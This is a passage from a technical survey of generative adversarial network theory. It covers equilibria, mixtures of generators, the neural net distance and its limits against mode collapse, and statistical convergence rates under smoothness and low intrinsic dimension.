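where V is the volume of the k-dimensional unit ball. With k = 20, K = 1 and n = 200,000, this is about 0.19. The bound holds for any list of n images, so it also excludes the short lists of Corollary 3.2.

But this requirement does not guarantee visible variety. The generator of Arora, Risteski and Zhang meets it with K = 1 because one can read the seed from the noise pixels, and those pixels alone keep the generator's output distribution away from every short list of images. Vardanyan and colleagues also limit how fast the generator's output may change with the seed, which rules out sudden jumps from one stored image to another.

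These constructions prove that a generator with little variety can pass the discriminator's test, but not that training finds such a generator. Arora, Risteski and Zhang leave open the possibility that training avoids these solutions, just as gradient descent seems to avoid bad local optima when it trains classifiers. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017), for example, searches for repeated images in a trained GAN's output and uses the birthday paradox to estimate how many distinct images the GAN can produce.

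## Whether the generator can win: equilibrium and mixtures of generators

The bounds so far compare a trained generator with the best one in its class, but they leave open how good that best one is. Arora and colleagues approached this from practice. GAN training often ends with a discriminator that does little better than guess, although μ may be far too complicated for a network of moderate size to reproduce. They asked whether it was "sheer luck" that so many real distributions lie close, in neural net distance, to something a compact network can generate, and proved that a large enough generator needs no luck. (Weak discriminators may also explain some of these wins, as Arjovsky and Bottou's experiment suggests.)

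### Pure, mixed and approximate equilibrium

Write F(u, v) for the GAN objective when the generator has parameters u and the discriminator has parameters v. A pure equilibrium is a pair (u*, v*) that neither player can improve on alone:

F(u*, v) ≤ F(u*, v*) ≤ F(u, v*) for all u and v

Rock-paper-scissors has no pure equilibrium, because every choice loses to some reply, but it has a mixed one in which both players choose each option with probability 1/3. Von Neumann's min-max theorem, which Arora and colleagues restate as Theorem 4.1, implies that such games have a value V. The generator has a mixed strategy that keeps the average of F at or below V against every discriminator, and the discriminator has one that keeps it at or above V against every generator. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) points out that a GAN is an infinite game, since the weights vary continuously.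 For infinite games, the theorem needs extra conditions, such as a continuous payoff and closed, bounded sets of parameters.

A mixed strategy for the generator is a probability distribution over networks, with a new network drawn for every image. Ordinary training returns one generator and one discriminator, so it can only settle at a pure equilibrium. Arora and colleagues compare such an equilibrium to the point where the gradient is zero and ordinary optimization stops. They suggest that the lack of an equilibrium may cause some of the instability of GAN training.

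An ε-approximate equilibrium has a value V such that no discriminator can raise the payoff above V + ε and no generator can lower it below V − ε.

### Three points on a circle

Arora and colleagues give two small examples in which the players never settle. The real data lie on a circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, with probability 1/3 each. In the first example, the generator has one parameter θ and always outputs the point at angle θ. The discriminator has one parameter ψ and gives high scores to points near ψ:

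D_ψ(τ) = exp(−10 · d(τ, ψ)²)

Here d is the angle between the two points in radians. The score is 1 at ψ and about 0.00002 at 60 degrees away. The payoff is the average score of the real data minus the score of the generated point.

Suppose θ = 0. The discriminator's best reply is to set ψ very near 120 or 240 degrees, where there is a third of the real data and no generated data, so the payoff is about 1/3. The generator then moves to ψ, which lowers the payoff to 1/3 − 1 = −2/3. The discriminator moves to another real point, the generator follows, and the cycle repeats forever.

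No choice of θ and ψ avoids this. For every θ, some real point is at least 120 degrees away, so the discriminator can reach a payoff of about 1/3. For every ψ, the generator can lower the payoff to about −2/3 or less. Because these payoffs differ by 1, even an approximate pure equilibrium would need an ε of about 1/2. A mixed equilibrium does exist. The generator chooses each of the three real points with probability 1/3, which reproduces μ, and the discriminator chooses ψ uniformly around the circle, which gives every point the same average score.

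The generator in this example is too simple to produce μ by itself. In the second example, the generator has three parameters and outputs each of θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ with probability 1/3, so it can match μ exactly. The discriminator's score is the average of three bumps like the one above, centred at ψ₁, ψ₂ and ψ₃.

All three generated points start at 0 degrees. Each of the discriminator's bumps contributes separately to the payoff, so each one moves to 120 or 240 degrees. With three bumps and two places, one place, say 120 degrees, gets at least two bumps and the highest score. The generator moves all three of its points there. The discriminator then moves its bumps to 0 and 240 degrees, and the cycle continues. Arora and colleagues prove that in every round the generated points coincide, lie within 0.1 radians of a real point, and are near a different real point than in the round before. Goodfellow's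 toy GAN behaved in much the same way, producing one cluster at a time.

The second game has a pure equilibrium, even though best responses that start from 0 degrees never reach it. In this equilibrium, both players put their three points at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the payoff is zero. The discriminator cannot raise the payoff, because the real and generated distributions are identical, and the generator cannot lower it, because the score is already at its maximum at all three points.

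### A mixture that wins against any small discriminator

Theorem 4.2 of Arora and colleagues shows that, for any μ, a finite mixture of generators can win. It assumes that the generator class can approximate any point mass, meaning that for every image x, some generator outputs something very close to x for almost every seed. A network can do this by ignoring its seed and storing x in the biases of its last layer. The theorem also keeps the assumptions of Theorem 3.1, applies the same limit L to the generators, and requires the networks to be L′-Lipschitz in their inputs.

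The proof first finds the value V of the game. A discriminator that always outputs 1/2 gets 2φ(1/2) against every generator, so V is at least 2φ(1/2). For the upper bound, the proof uses an infinite mixture of generators that draws x from μ and then uses a generator whose output is within ζ of x on average. The mixture's Wasserstein distance from μ is at most ζ. Since the discriminators are Lipschitz in their inputs, none of them can get more than 2φ(1/2) plus a multiple of L_φL′ζ. Letting ζ go to zero gives V = 2φ(1/2).

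An infinite mixture is of no practical use, so the next step draws T generators at random from it and gives each the weight 1/T. For one discriminator fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that this sample does worse than the infinite mixture by ε/2 or more. The bound is exp(−ε²T/(8Δ²)). An ε-net then extends the result to all discriminators with p parameters, as in Theorem 3.1, and

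T = C Δ² p log(L L′ L_φ p/ε) / ε²

generators are enough for some constant C. Together with the discriminator that always outputs 1/2, they form an ε-approximate equilibrium. For the million-parameter example used earlier, T is again about 1.6 billion.

The construction is almost the same as in Corollary 3.2. Drawing T near-point masses from the infinite mixture amounts to drawing T images from μ and storing them. Arora and colleagues also describe a version with simple Gaussians, infinite mixtures of which can approximate any density. Sampling T of these Gaussians gives T blurred images instead of T sharp ones.

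All generators get the same payoff against a discriminator that always gives the same answer, so none can gain by changing. Any generator within ε of μ in neural net distance therefore forms an ε-approximate pure equilibrium with this constant discriminator. Proving that the generator can win means proving that the modelling error, the smallest distance from μ within the generator class, is at most ε.

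An equilibrium of this kind is not evidence that the generator has learned the distribution. The proof makes no assumption about μ. A generator that reproduces μ exactly and one that repeats a short list of images can both be in equilibrium with the same discriminator, at almost the same payoff. The constant discriminator also has zero gradient with respect to its input, so it gives the generator no training signal to produce more varied images.

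### Folding the mixture into one network

To get a pure equilibrium, Arora and colleagues build a single network that behaves like the mixture. Besides the usual seed h, it takes a standard Gaussian number h₀, which selects the generator. They divide the real line into T intervals, one for each generator, so that h₀ is equally likely to fall in any of them. For T = 2, the division is at zero, so a negative h₀ selects the first generator and a positive one selects the second.

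Two ReLU units can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 across a short stretch around a cut point z:

f(h₀) = max{(h₀ − z + δ/2)/δ, 0} − max{(h₀ − z − δ/2)/δ, 0}

Differences between neighbouring functions of this kind give T switches x₁, …, x_T. Except in the short stretches around the cuts, x_i is 1 when h₀ is in the i-th interval and 0 when it is in another. The network passes h through all T generators at once and subtracts a very large multiple of 1 − x_i from the input of each ReLU in the i-th generator's last layer. This forces the generator's output to zero when x_i is 0 and leaves it unchanged when x_i is 1. One more layer sums the T outputs, of which all but one are normally zero.

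The selector makes mistakes only when h₀ falls close to a cut, and narrower stretches make this as rare as one likes. If it happens with probability at most ε/(4Δ), the payoff changes by at most ε/2. Starting from a mixture with error ε/2 keeps the total within ε. This is Theorem 4.3. Since the new network contains T generators with p parameters each, its size is of the order

Δ² p² log(L L′ L_φ p/ε) / ε²

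For p = 1 million and ε = 0.1, the generator has about 1.6 × 10^15 parameters, 64 million times as many as the networks Huang and colleagues compared. The proof covers only discriminators with p parameters, so a discriminator as large as the new generator might still win. The theorem shows that a generator can win without μ having any special property, but it cannot explain why generators of ordinary size do well.

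In the version published at ICML in 2017, Arora and colleagues proved the pure equilibrium result only for the Wasserstein objective, φ(t) = t. Their later version covers other concave measuring functions and, according to a footnote, the original GAN. This must refer to the GAN objective with the modified logarithm, because the proof needs a bounded φ. The later version's conclusion still mentions only the Wasserstein case.

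Ordinary architectures have no selector, and Arora and colleagues left open whether convolutional GANs have pure equilibria. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result for standard fully connected networks, using the fact that a wide network contains combinations of narrower ones. For example, K discriminators placed side by side, with their outputs averaged in the last layer, are one discriminator with K times as many parameters. A wide ReLU generator can likewise approximate a mixture of smaller generators.

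Their theorem covers payoffs that are linear in the discriminator function and in the generated distribution, such as the Wasserstein GAN's. It says that some pair of networks with p parameters is in approximate equilibrium against subnetworks with roughly

ε √(p / log(R√p/ε))

parameters, where R limits the size of each weight. With 25 million parameters, ε = 0.1, R = 100 and the theorem's constant set to 1, the subnetworks have only about 130 parameters. The proof also requires the generator's seed to be a single number. Gidel and colleagues tested longer seeds on Colonel Blotto, a game of dividing troops among battlefields. Small networks with 16-dimensional seeds learned strategies that were increasingly hard to exploit.

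### MIX+GAN

The mixture result led Arora and colleagues to MIX+GAN, which trains several generators and several discriminators together. The generators share one architecture but have separate parameters, as do the discriminators. Each network has a trainable weight, which for a generator is the probability that it supplies the next image. Training uses the weighted average of F over all generator-discriminator pairs. Some weights tended to shrink towards zero, so the method adds a penalty to keep them from becoming too unequal.

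In 2017, Arora and colleagues tested mixtures on CIFAR-10 with DCGAN (a standard convolutional GAN) and the Wasserstein GAN. Memory limited them to about five generators and five discriminators. They measured the Inception Score, which is higher when a pretrained classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the sample.

| Model | Inception Score | Trained with class labels |
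|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, best earlier variant | 7.16 | Yes |
| DCGAN, five times larger | 7.34 | Yes |
| MIX+DCGAN, five components | 7.72 | Yes |
| Wasserstein GAN | 3.82 | No |
| MIX+Wasserstein GAN, five components | 4.04 | No |
| Real images | 11.24 | – |

The larger DCGAN has about as many parameters as the mixture and was tuned over 27 combinations of settings. Its score of 7.34 suggests that extra parameters alone do not explain the mixture's advantage. The Wasserstein comparison has no control of matching size, so its gain of 0.22 could come from extra parameters. Neither comparison separates the effect of using several generators from that of using several discriminators.

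Other GANs of the time scored higher than MIX+DCGAN, including one at 8.59, and attempts to apply the mixture to that model lowered its scores. The evidence for greater stability is inconsistent, because the mixture of Wasserstein GANs reached a lower loss than the single one, but its loss fell less smoothly. Theorem 4.2 gives no guarantee for a mixture of five, and better scores do not show that training reached an equilibrium. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* found duplicates in MIX+DCGAN's output, so the mixture did not remove repetition either.

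### GANs without an equilibrium

A GAN may have no equilibrium when the generator is too limited to match the data. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proved this for Gaussian data with standard deviation σ above 1 and a linear generator that can shift its Gaussian seed but not stretch it. The result covers the original GAN with unlimited discriminators and, in one dimension, the Wasserstein GAN.

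In one dimension with σ = 2, the generator's best distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since the real data are more spread out, the best 1-Lipschitz discriminator against it is D(x) = |x|, which gives a payoff of about 0.8. But if this discriminator stays fixed, the generator can do better by moving its mean to 3, which lowers the payoff to about −1.4. The best generator and the best discriminator against it are therefore not in equilibrium, and the theorem shows that no other pair is either.

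This does not contradict Theorem 4.3, which allows a much larger generator and an error of ε. An equilibrium can still exist when the generator is limited. In one dimension, if the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce, the best discriminator is −|x|, and moving away from zero does not improve the generator's objective. For GANs that fit stationary Gaussian processes, *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (2022) reports that a finite sample alone can prevent an equilibrium from existing, even when the generator can produce the true distribution.

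Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested trained GANs. They trained three common types on handwritten digits and on CelebA faces for 200,000 generator updates, then froze the discriminator and continued to train the generator. At a pure equilibrium, even a local one that rules out only small improvements, the generator could not have lowered the objective. In all six experiments, the objective fell rapidly and the images lost all their quality. The GANs had therefore not been at such an equilibrium, even though they had produced good images.

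*UCD* (2025) provides similar evidence from a different test, for GANs that generate images of a requested class. Close to equilibrium, the discriminator should also work as a classifier. On 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet images, the discriminator of a leading GAN ranked the correct class in its top three only 10 per cent of the time, and in its top ten only 20 per cent of the time.

Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a weaker condition, the proximal equilibrium, which lets the discriminator adjust to a change in the generator but charges it for moving far:

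V_prox(G, D) = max over D′ of V(G, D′) − (λ/2) ‖D′ − D‖²

A very large λ keeps the discriminator from adjusting, so the condition becomes the ordinary equilibrium. With λ = 0, the discriminator can adjust freely, and the condition only requires the generator to be the best one against an optimal discriminator. When the test was repeated with λ = 0.1, the objective hardly changed and the images stayed intact. Training on this objective raised the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 by 0.4 to 1.7 in all four comparisons. The trained generators thus seem to depend on a discriminator that keeps adjusting.

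### Why existence does not give convergence

Even when an equilibrium exists, gradient training may not find it. In the game F(x, y) = xy, one player changes x to lower F, the other changes y to raise it, and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). If both take simultaneous gradient steps of size η, their squared distance from (0, 0) grows by a factor of 1 + η² at each step, so they spiral outwards. Training a neural GAN is harder still, because its objective is neither convex in the generator's parameters nor concave in the discriminator's. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical conditions for global convergence therefore do not hold.

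Recent convergence proofs modify the game or restrict where training starts. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) studies a toy GAN with a few parameters, which oscillates under plain gradient training. Adding a penalty that pulls the generator towards a running average of its own past parameters makes training converge if it starts near the equilibrium.

Other work looks for mixed equilibria by evolving a distribution over parameters, usually with an entropy term that keeps the distribution spread out. *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2025) proves exponentially fast convergence for a method that averages gradients over time. *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* (2026) proves exponentially fast convergence for a method without that averaging, when it starts close to the equilibrium.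 *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow* (2026) reports that this second method can oscillate. All three papers study distributions over parameters, whereas a GAN user trains one pair of networks.

*Dictionary-Transform Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) studies a GAN whose generator is a learned dictionary and whose discriminator is a learned transform. It shows that the value of an equilibrium on N samples approaches the value of the population equilibrium at the rate 1/√N. The result does not address whether training reaches these equilibria.

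*Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) connects the difficulty of training to mode collapse. It assumes that the discriminator is always optimal and can be any continuous function, and it treats the positions of n generated points as the variables. With the original GAN loss, every arrangement that places all the generated points on real points, but more than one on the same real point, is a strict local minimum. There are nⁿ − n! of these arrangements, or almost 10 billion for n = 10.

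In an example with two real points and two generated points, the loss is −0.48 if both generated points sit on the same real point and −0.69 if they cover both. Moving one generated point to get from the first state to the second raises the loss to −0.35 until that point reaches the other real point. The relativistic loss, which compares each generated point with a real one, is already −0.35 in the first state, so the same move never increases it. Sun and colleagues prove that for this loss, every arrangement of generated points has a path to the global minimum along which the loss never rises, though they caution that an algorithm need not follow it. In their setting, the global minimum is the training set, so a generator that reaches it has memorized the data.

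## How far a small neural net distance controls other distances

A generator that repeats a short list of images can be very close to μ in neural net distance. Zhang and colleagues responded to this criticism of the distance by asking when it determines the distribution. They call a class F discriminative if d_F(μ, ν) = 0 only when μ = ν, and they proved that very small classes meet this condition.

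By their Theorem 2.2, F is discriminative if its span can uniformly approximate every bounded continuous function. The span is the set of all linear combinations w₀ + w₁f₁ + … + w_nf_n of discriminators in F, and uniform approximation means that the error can be made as small as one likes at every point at once. If every f in F has the same average under μ and ν, then so does every function in the span, and so does every function that the span uniformly approximates. Under the condition, this covers all bounded continuous functions, whose averages determine a distribution, so μ and ν are equal. If the data lie in a closed and bounded region, the condition is also necessary.

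Single ReLU neurons satisfy this condition because their linear combinations are the networks with one hidden layer of any width, which can approximate every continuous function on a closed and bounded region. No individual discriminator has to be powerful. By Corollary 2.4, weight vectors of length at most 1 are enough, because doubling a ReLU neuron's weights only doubles its output, which a coefficient in the combination can do instead.

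Zhang and colleagues write that bounded weights are not enough to make a class of smooth neurons, such as the sigmoid σ, discriminative. This seems wrong. For one-dimensional x, the difference σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b), divided by h, approaches xσ′(wx + b) as h shrinks. Repeating the step at w = 0 produces multiples of x², x³ and so on, and polynomials can approximate every continuous function on a bounded interval. However, these combinations of neurons need coefficients of size 1/h, 1/h² and so on, so a class can be discriminative and still extremely weak.

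The original GAN needs a further argument because its objective is nonlinear. Zhang and colleagues write that objective as a difference of averages minus a penalty that is never negative. Multiplying the discriminator's output before its final activation function by a small number α shrinks the difference of averages in proportion to α, but the penalty shrinks faster. Any difference in the averages would therefore make the objective positive for small enough α. If the objective is zero, these outputs have equal averages under μ and ν, and the span condition applies to them.

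### Convergence in distribution

Trained GANs do not reach a distance of exactly zero, so Theorem 2.5 considers a sequence of generators whose distance from μ approaches zero. A sequence of distributions ν₁, ν₂, … converges in distribution to μ if the average of every bounded continuous function under ν_n approaches its average under μ. For example, a generator that always outputs 1/n converges in distribution to one that always outputs 0, although their total variation distance is 1 for every n.

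Under the span condition, d_F(μ, ν_n) → 0 implies that ν_n converges to μ in distribution. The converse holds if a single constant bounds the values and slopes of all the discriminators. In a bounded region, the same sequences therefore converge under the distance defined by single ReLU neurons and under the Wasserstein distance.

This is consistent with the short lists of Arora and colleagues. If μ has a density, a generator with a fixed list has a small but positive distance from μ. The distance can approach zero only if the list grows without limit, and growing lists of random draws from μ do converge to μ in distribution. But the theorem guarantees nothing at a particular value of d_F, such as 0.01. Such a guarantee requires knowing how fast other distances shrink as d_F does.

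### The variation norm and the rate

Write t for d_F(μ, ν), and let g = w₀ + w₁f₁ + … + w_nf_n be a function in the span. The averages of each f_i differ by at most t, so

|E_μ[g] − E_ν[g]| ≤ (|w₁| + … + |w_n|) · t

The variation norm of g is the smallest total weight |w₁| + … + |w_n| among all ways of writing g like this. Proposition 2.6 states that the averages of g differ by at most t times the variation norm of g.

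Suppose the data lie on a line and F contains the neurons max{x − a, 0} for every a. A triangular bump of height 1 that falls to zero at a distance h on either side of its peak is a combination of three neurons with weights 1/h, −2/h and 1/h, so its variation norm is 4/h. With t = 0.01 and h = 0.5, the average of the bump differs by at most 0.08 between the two distributions. With h = 0.01, the bound is 4, which is useless because the bump's values lie between 0 and 1. A small neural net distance thus controls coarse features much better than fine ones.

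Larger discriminator classes give smaller variation norms, and Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason to use larger and deeper networks. But only allowing larger output weights does not help, because multiplying every discriminator by 100 divides the norm of g by 100 and multiplies t and its sampling error by 100.

Many functions are outside the span and can only be approximated. Suppose that combinations with total weight at most r approximate g to within e(r). Replacing g by its approximation changes each of the two averages by at most e(r), so Proposition 2.7 gives

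|E_μ[g] − E_ν[g]| ≤ 2e(r) + r·t for every r

A larger r improves the approximation but increases the second term. If e(r) falls like r^(−κ), the best r is of order t^(−1/(κ+1)), which gives a bound of order t^(κ/(κ+1)).

Zhang and colleagues applied this to the bounded Lipschitz distance, which is the largest difference in average over functions whose values lie between −1 and 1 and whose slope is at most 1. For data in a ball of radius 1, it equals the Wasserstein distance, because a 1-Lipschitz function varies by at most 2 across the ball and can be shifted to lie between −1 and 1. A result by Bach gives κ = 2/(d + 1) for single ReLU neurons, apart from logarithms. Corollary 2.8 follows:

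bounded Lipschitz distance ≤ constant × t^(2/(d+3)), up to logarithms

The table uses a constant of 1 and omits the logarithms. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072.

| Dimension d | Exponent 2/(d+3) | Bound when t = 0.01 | t needed for a bound of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.087 | 0.67 | 0.0003 |
| 3,072 | 0.00065 | 0.997 | about 10^(−463) |

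For the images, the bound is almost uninformative, because even a generator that always outputs the centre of the ball is within a Wasserstein distance of 1 of every possible μ.

A better proof could not improve this bound much. Let μ be uniform on the ball, and consider a generator that samples uniformly from m fixed random draws from μ. When the discriminators are single neurons, its neural net distance t from μ is at most a constant times m^(−1/2). Its Wasserstein distance from μ is at least another constant times m^(−1/d), which is true for any μ with a density. The Wasserstein distance is therefore at least a constant times t^(2/d), so no bound of this kind can have an exponent larger than 2/d. The same limit on the exponent holds for any fixed class of networks whose sampling error falls like m^(−1/2), though a larger network can improve the constant.

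With no modelling or optimization error, t is about m^(−1/2), and the bounded Lipschitz distance between μ and the trained generator falls at a rate of m^(−1/(d+3)). Zhang and colleagues attribute this slow rate to the bounded Lipschitz distance rather than the training method, since training directly on it gives a hardly better rate of m^(−1/d).

*On the Regularity and Generalization of One-Step Wasserstein-guided Generative Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this with an analysis of DeepParticle, a method without a discriminator. DeepParticle computes a Wasserstein distance between samples directly and trains a one-step generator to reduce it. The paper considers target distributions that come from differential equations and proves that the best map from seeds to data is fairly regular. Even with this regularity, the excess error falls only like m^(−1/d) when d is above 4.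 The paper's experiments agreed with the predicted rates.

### KL divergence and test likelihood

The test likelihood of a generative model is the average, over unseen real data, of the logarithm of the density that the model assigns to each point. KL(μ‖ν) measures how far this average falls short of the best possible value. Proposition 2.9 of Zhang and colleagues uses the identity

KL(μ‖ν) + KL(ν‖μ) = E_μ[log(μ/ν)] − E_ν[log(μ/ν)]

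The right-hand side is the difference between the averages of a single function, the log density ratio, under the two distributions. If this function is in the span of F and has variation norm Λ, the sum of the two divergences is at most Λt.

Two Gaussians on a line with standard deviation σ and means a distance θ apart have a log density ratio that is linear with slope θ/σ². If F contains the scores x and −x and no steeper function, then t = θ and the bound is θ²/σ², which is the exact value. When θ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0001 for σ = 1 and 100 for σ = 0.001, although t is 0.01 in both cases. A small neural net distance therefore implies less about likelihood when the distributions are narrower.

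Real images are thought to lie near thin surfaces in pixel space, where densities are very sharply peaked or do not exist, so Λ is huge or infinite. Λ is also infinite for a generator that outputs stored images, because its KL divergence from a continuous μ is infinite while t stays bounded.

Corollary 3.5 turns the identity into a bound for trained generators. It requires the log density ratio between μ and every available generator to be in the span, with a variation norm of at most Λ. KL(μ‖ν_m) is then at most Λ times the sum of the sampling, modelling and optimization errors. The printed modelling error omits a factor of √2 that appears in the proof. Unlike the bounds on d_F, this one depends on the size of the generator class. Enlarging the class reduces the modelling error but may add generators whose log density ratios have larger variation norms, which increases Λ.

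Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains experiments by Danihelka and colleagues and by Grover and colleagues, who trained GANs whose generators had computable densities. In these experiments, likelihood on both training and test data tended to fall as the GAN loss improved. The theory allows likelihood to fall, but the lack of a useful upper bound does not show that it must.

*Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling* (2026) reaches a similar condition by limiting the discriminator's slope to L and letting L grow. If the density ratio is bounded, the best discriminator converges to the one that defines the KL divergence. The paper proposes raising L gradually during training, but it is not yet known whether that improves the samples.

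### Smooth distributions with very simple discriminators

The generator that replays a short list of images limits what a fixed discriminator class can guarantee when ν may be any distribution. Stronger guarantees are possible if μ and ν both have smooth densities, which rules out this generator because its distribution has no density.

Gerber, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Density estimation using the perceptron*, proved such a guarantee for discriminators that output 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. They assume that both densities lie in the unit ball and have smoothness s, which means roughly that their first s derivatives exist and are not too large. Then

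total variation distance ≤ constant × t^(2s/(2s+d+1))

Half-spaces detect broad differences between densities well but fine ripples poorly, because the ripples mostly cancel out over a large region. Smoothness limits how strong the ripples can be. Gerber and colleagues also constructed pairs of densities that differ by ripples of nearly a single frequency, which show that the exponent is the best possible.

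For s = 1 the exponent is 2/(d + 3), the same as for ReLU neurons, though the bound now controls a much stronger distance. An exponent of 1/2 in 3,072 dimensions would require densities with about 1,500 derivatives.

A generator that minimizes this distance to m real samples is within total variation distance of order m^(−s/(2s+d+1)) of μ. The best possible rate for any method is m^(−s/(2s+d)), so using very simple discriminators worsens the rate only slightly. This result requires every generator in the class to be smooth enough, and Gerber and colleagues acknowledge that it is not easy to design networks with that property or to verify it.

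For mixtures of Gaussians with unit variance and centres in the unit ball, the rate is (log m)^((d+1)/2)/√m. The dimension d now affects only the power of the logarithm. With 50,000 samples, this expression is about 0.16 in two dimensions. In 20 dimensions, it falls below 1 only when m exceeds 10^41.

Finding the best half-space for two samples is computationally hard in high dimensions. Gerber and colleagues therefore average the squared difference over all half-spaces. The result is proportional to the square of a known quantity called the energy distance:

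energy distance² = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Here X and X′ are independent draws from μ, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from ν. One can compute this distance directly from pairs of samples, without training a discriminator. A modified version comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate. It also gives a stopping rule for training because, for smooth densities, a small enough value on the samples guarantees that the current generator is close to μ in total variation.

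Half-spaces are much less efficient for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. With s = 1, d = 2 and a total variation distance of 0.1, a test based on the best half-space can need about 10^5 samples, while the best known test needs about 10^3, ignoring constants and logarithms. A class that is nearly optimal for fitting a generator may therefore be a poor choice for checking the result.

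### Discriminators that grow with the sample

Statisticians have instead mostly let the discriminator class grow with the amount of data until it approximates all the functions that define a strong distance. Liang (2017), in *How Well Can Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Densities*, studied densities of smoothness s on the unit cube. He replaced the empirical distribution in the GAN objective with a smoothed version, which amounts to adding random noise to each training image whenever the algorithm draws it.

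Liang assumed that the discriminator networks approximate every 1-Lipschitz function to within ω and that the generators approximate every density in the class to within ω. The expected Wasserstein distance from μ to the trained generator is then at most

constant × (ω + m^(−(s+1)/(2s+2+d)))

No method can achieve a better rate than m^(−(s+1)/(2s+d)), which, when d is large, is almost the same as Liang's bound with smoothing. Without smoothing, his bound is m^(−1/d), however smooth the density is. He describes smoothing as a theoretical remedy for mode collapse.

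The improvement is negligible for data with as many dimensions as images. For 50,000 images with d = 3,072 and s = 1, the smoothed rate is 0.993 and the unsmoothed rate is 0.996. With 1,000 derivatives (s = 1,000), the smoothed rate would be about 0.12, but there is no reason to expect a distribution of photographs to be that smooth.

The discriminators would also have to be very large, because the number of parameters needed to approximate all 1-Lipschitz functions to within ω grows roughly like (1/ω)^d. Even with d = 20, a network with 25 million parameters corresponds to an ω of about 0.43, ignoring constants.

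Jiao and colleagues show that larger discriminators need not increase the sampling error for the real data, even though they can fit more noise. Their bound uses the smaller of two sampling errors, one for the discriminator networks and one for the class of functions that defines the final distance. The second error does not depend on the size of the networks, so it limits how much a larger discriminator can increase the bound's sampling term.

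The most promising results assume that the data have few intrinsic dimensions. Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard (2023), in *Wasserstein GANs are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, assume that a map with s + 1 derivatives turns k uniform random numbers into the data. According to Gerber and colleagues, the Wasserstein distance then falls like m^(−(s+1)/(2s+k)), up to logarithms, where m is the number of training samples. The exponent does not depend on the number of pixels. The paper gave the first proof that a GAN achieves the best possible rate in this distance.

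For k above 2, this rate is also faster than the m^(−1/k) rate at which the training set itself approaches μ. With k = 20, s = 1 and 50,000 images, this rate gives about 0.37 and m^(−1/k) gives about 0.58. Subject to the unknown constants, a generator with this guarantee must be closer to μ than one that replays its training data once m is large enough. This does not follow from any bound on d_F for a fixed F.

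Low dimension without smoothness is not enough to rule out copying. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) describes results in which the error of a Wasserstein GAN depends on the Minkowski dimension of the data, which is k if the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the data grows like r^(−k). The training set has roughly the rate m^(−1/k) in this case, so a generator could reach that rate by copying it. Birrell notes that the dependence on intrinsic dimension carries over to GANs with nonlinear objectives. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) proves comparable rates for diffusion models, including for unbounded data.

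The table lists the rates for m real samples. Each assumes that training finds the best generator and that the modelling error is negligible.

| Result | Main assumption | Distance | Rate, up to logarithms | Does it escape the pixel dimension d? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Data in the unit ball, single ReLU neurons | Bounded Lipschitz | m^(−1/(d+3)) | No |
| Gerber and colleagues | μ and all generators have smoothness s | Total variation | m^(−s/(2s+d+1)) | Only if s is comparable to d |
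| Gerber and colleagues | Gaussian mixtures | Total variation | m^(−1/2) | In the power of m, but not in the logarithm |
| Liang | Density of smoothness s, growing networks | Wasserstein | m^(−(s+1)/(2s+2+d)) | Only if s is comparable to d |
| Stéphanovitch and colleagues | Smooth map from k random numbers | Wasserstein | m^(−(s+1)/(2s+k)) | Yes, k replaces d |

These methods also need information that a practitioner lacks. Gerber and colleagues point out that the discriminators of Stéphanovitch and colleagues depend on the sample size and the smoothness of the data. *Generative model for optimal density estimation on unknown manifold* (2025) likewise uses the smoothness and the intrinsic dimension to set the resolution of its function classes. Unlike an ordinary convolutional network, its generator consists of several smooth pieces that together cover the surface on which the data lie.

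An older method by Yatracos, which Gerber and colleagues describe, derives the discriminators from the generators instead. It starts with a finite list of distributions such that every generator in the class is within ε of one of them in total variation. For each pair on the list, one discriminator outputs 1 where the first distribution's density is at least as high as the second's, and 0 elsewhere. The resulting distance between any two generators in the class matches their total variation distance up to an error of order ε. Gerber and colleagues consider this distance impractical to compute because it requires the whole list.

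## Discriminators matched to the generator, and a cryptographic limit

*Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai, Ma and Risteski, 2019) also derives the discriminators from the generators, but uses a single network design instead of Yatracos's list.

They wanted to resolve a dilemma that follows from the results of Arora and colleagues. Discriminators as powerful as all 1-Lipschitz functions overfit, while discriminators of limited size fail to detect lost modes and accept a generator that repeats a short list of images. But if the generator network cannot produce such a list, the discriminators do not have to detect it, and a fairly small class of discriminators may be strong enough for every comparison that training can require.

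Bai and colleagues call this property restricted approximability. A discriminator class F has it if, for every ν in the generator class,

γ_L(W(μ, ν)) ≲ d_F(μ, ν) ≲ γ_U(W(μ, ν))

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, ≲ means "at most a constant times", and γ_L and γ_U are increasing functions that equal zero at zero. In most of their results γ_U(t) = t and γ_L(t) = t^α, with α between 1 and 2. They also assume that μ belongs to the generator class, so there is no modelling error.

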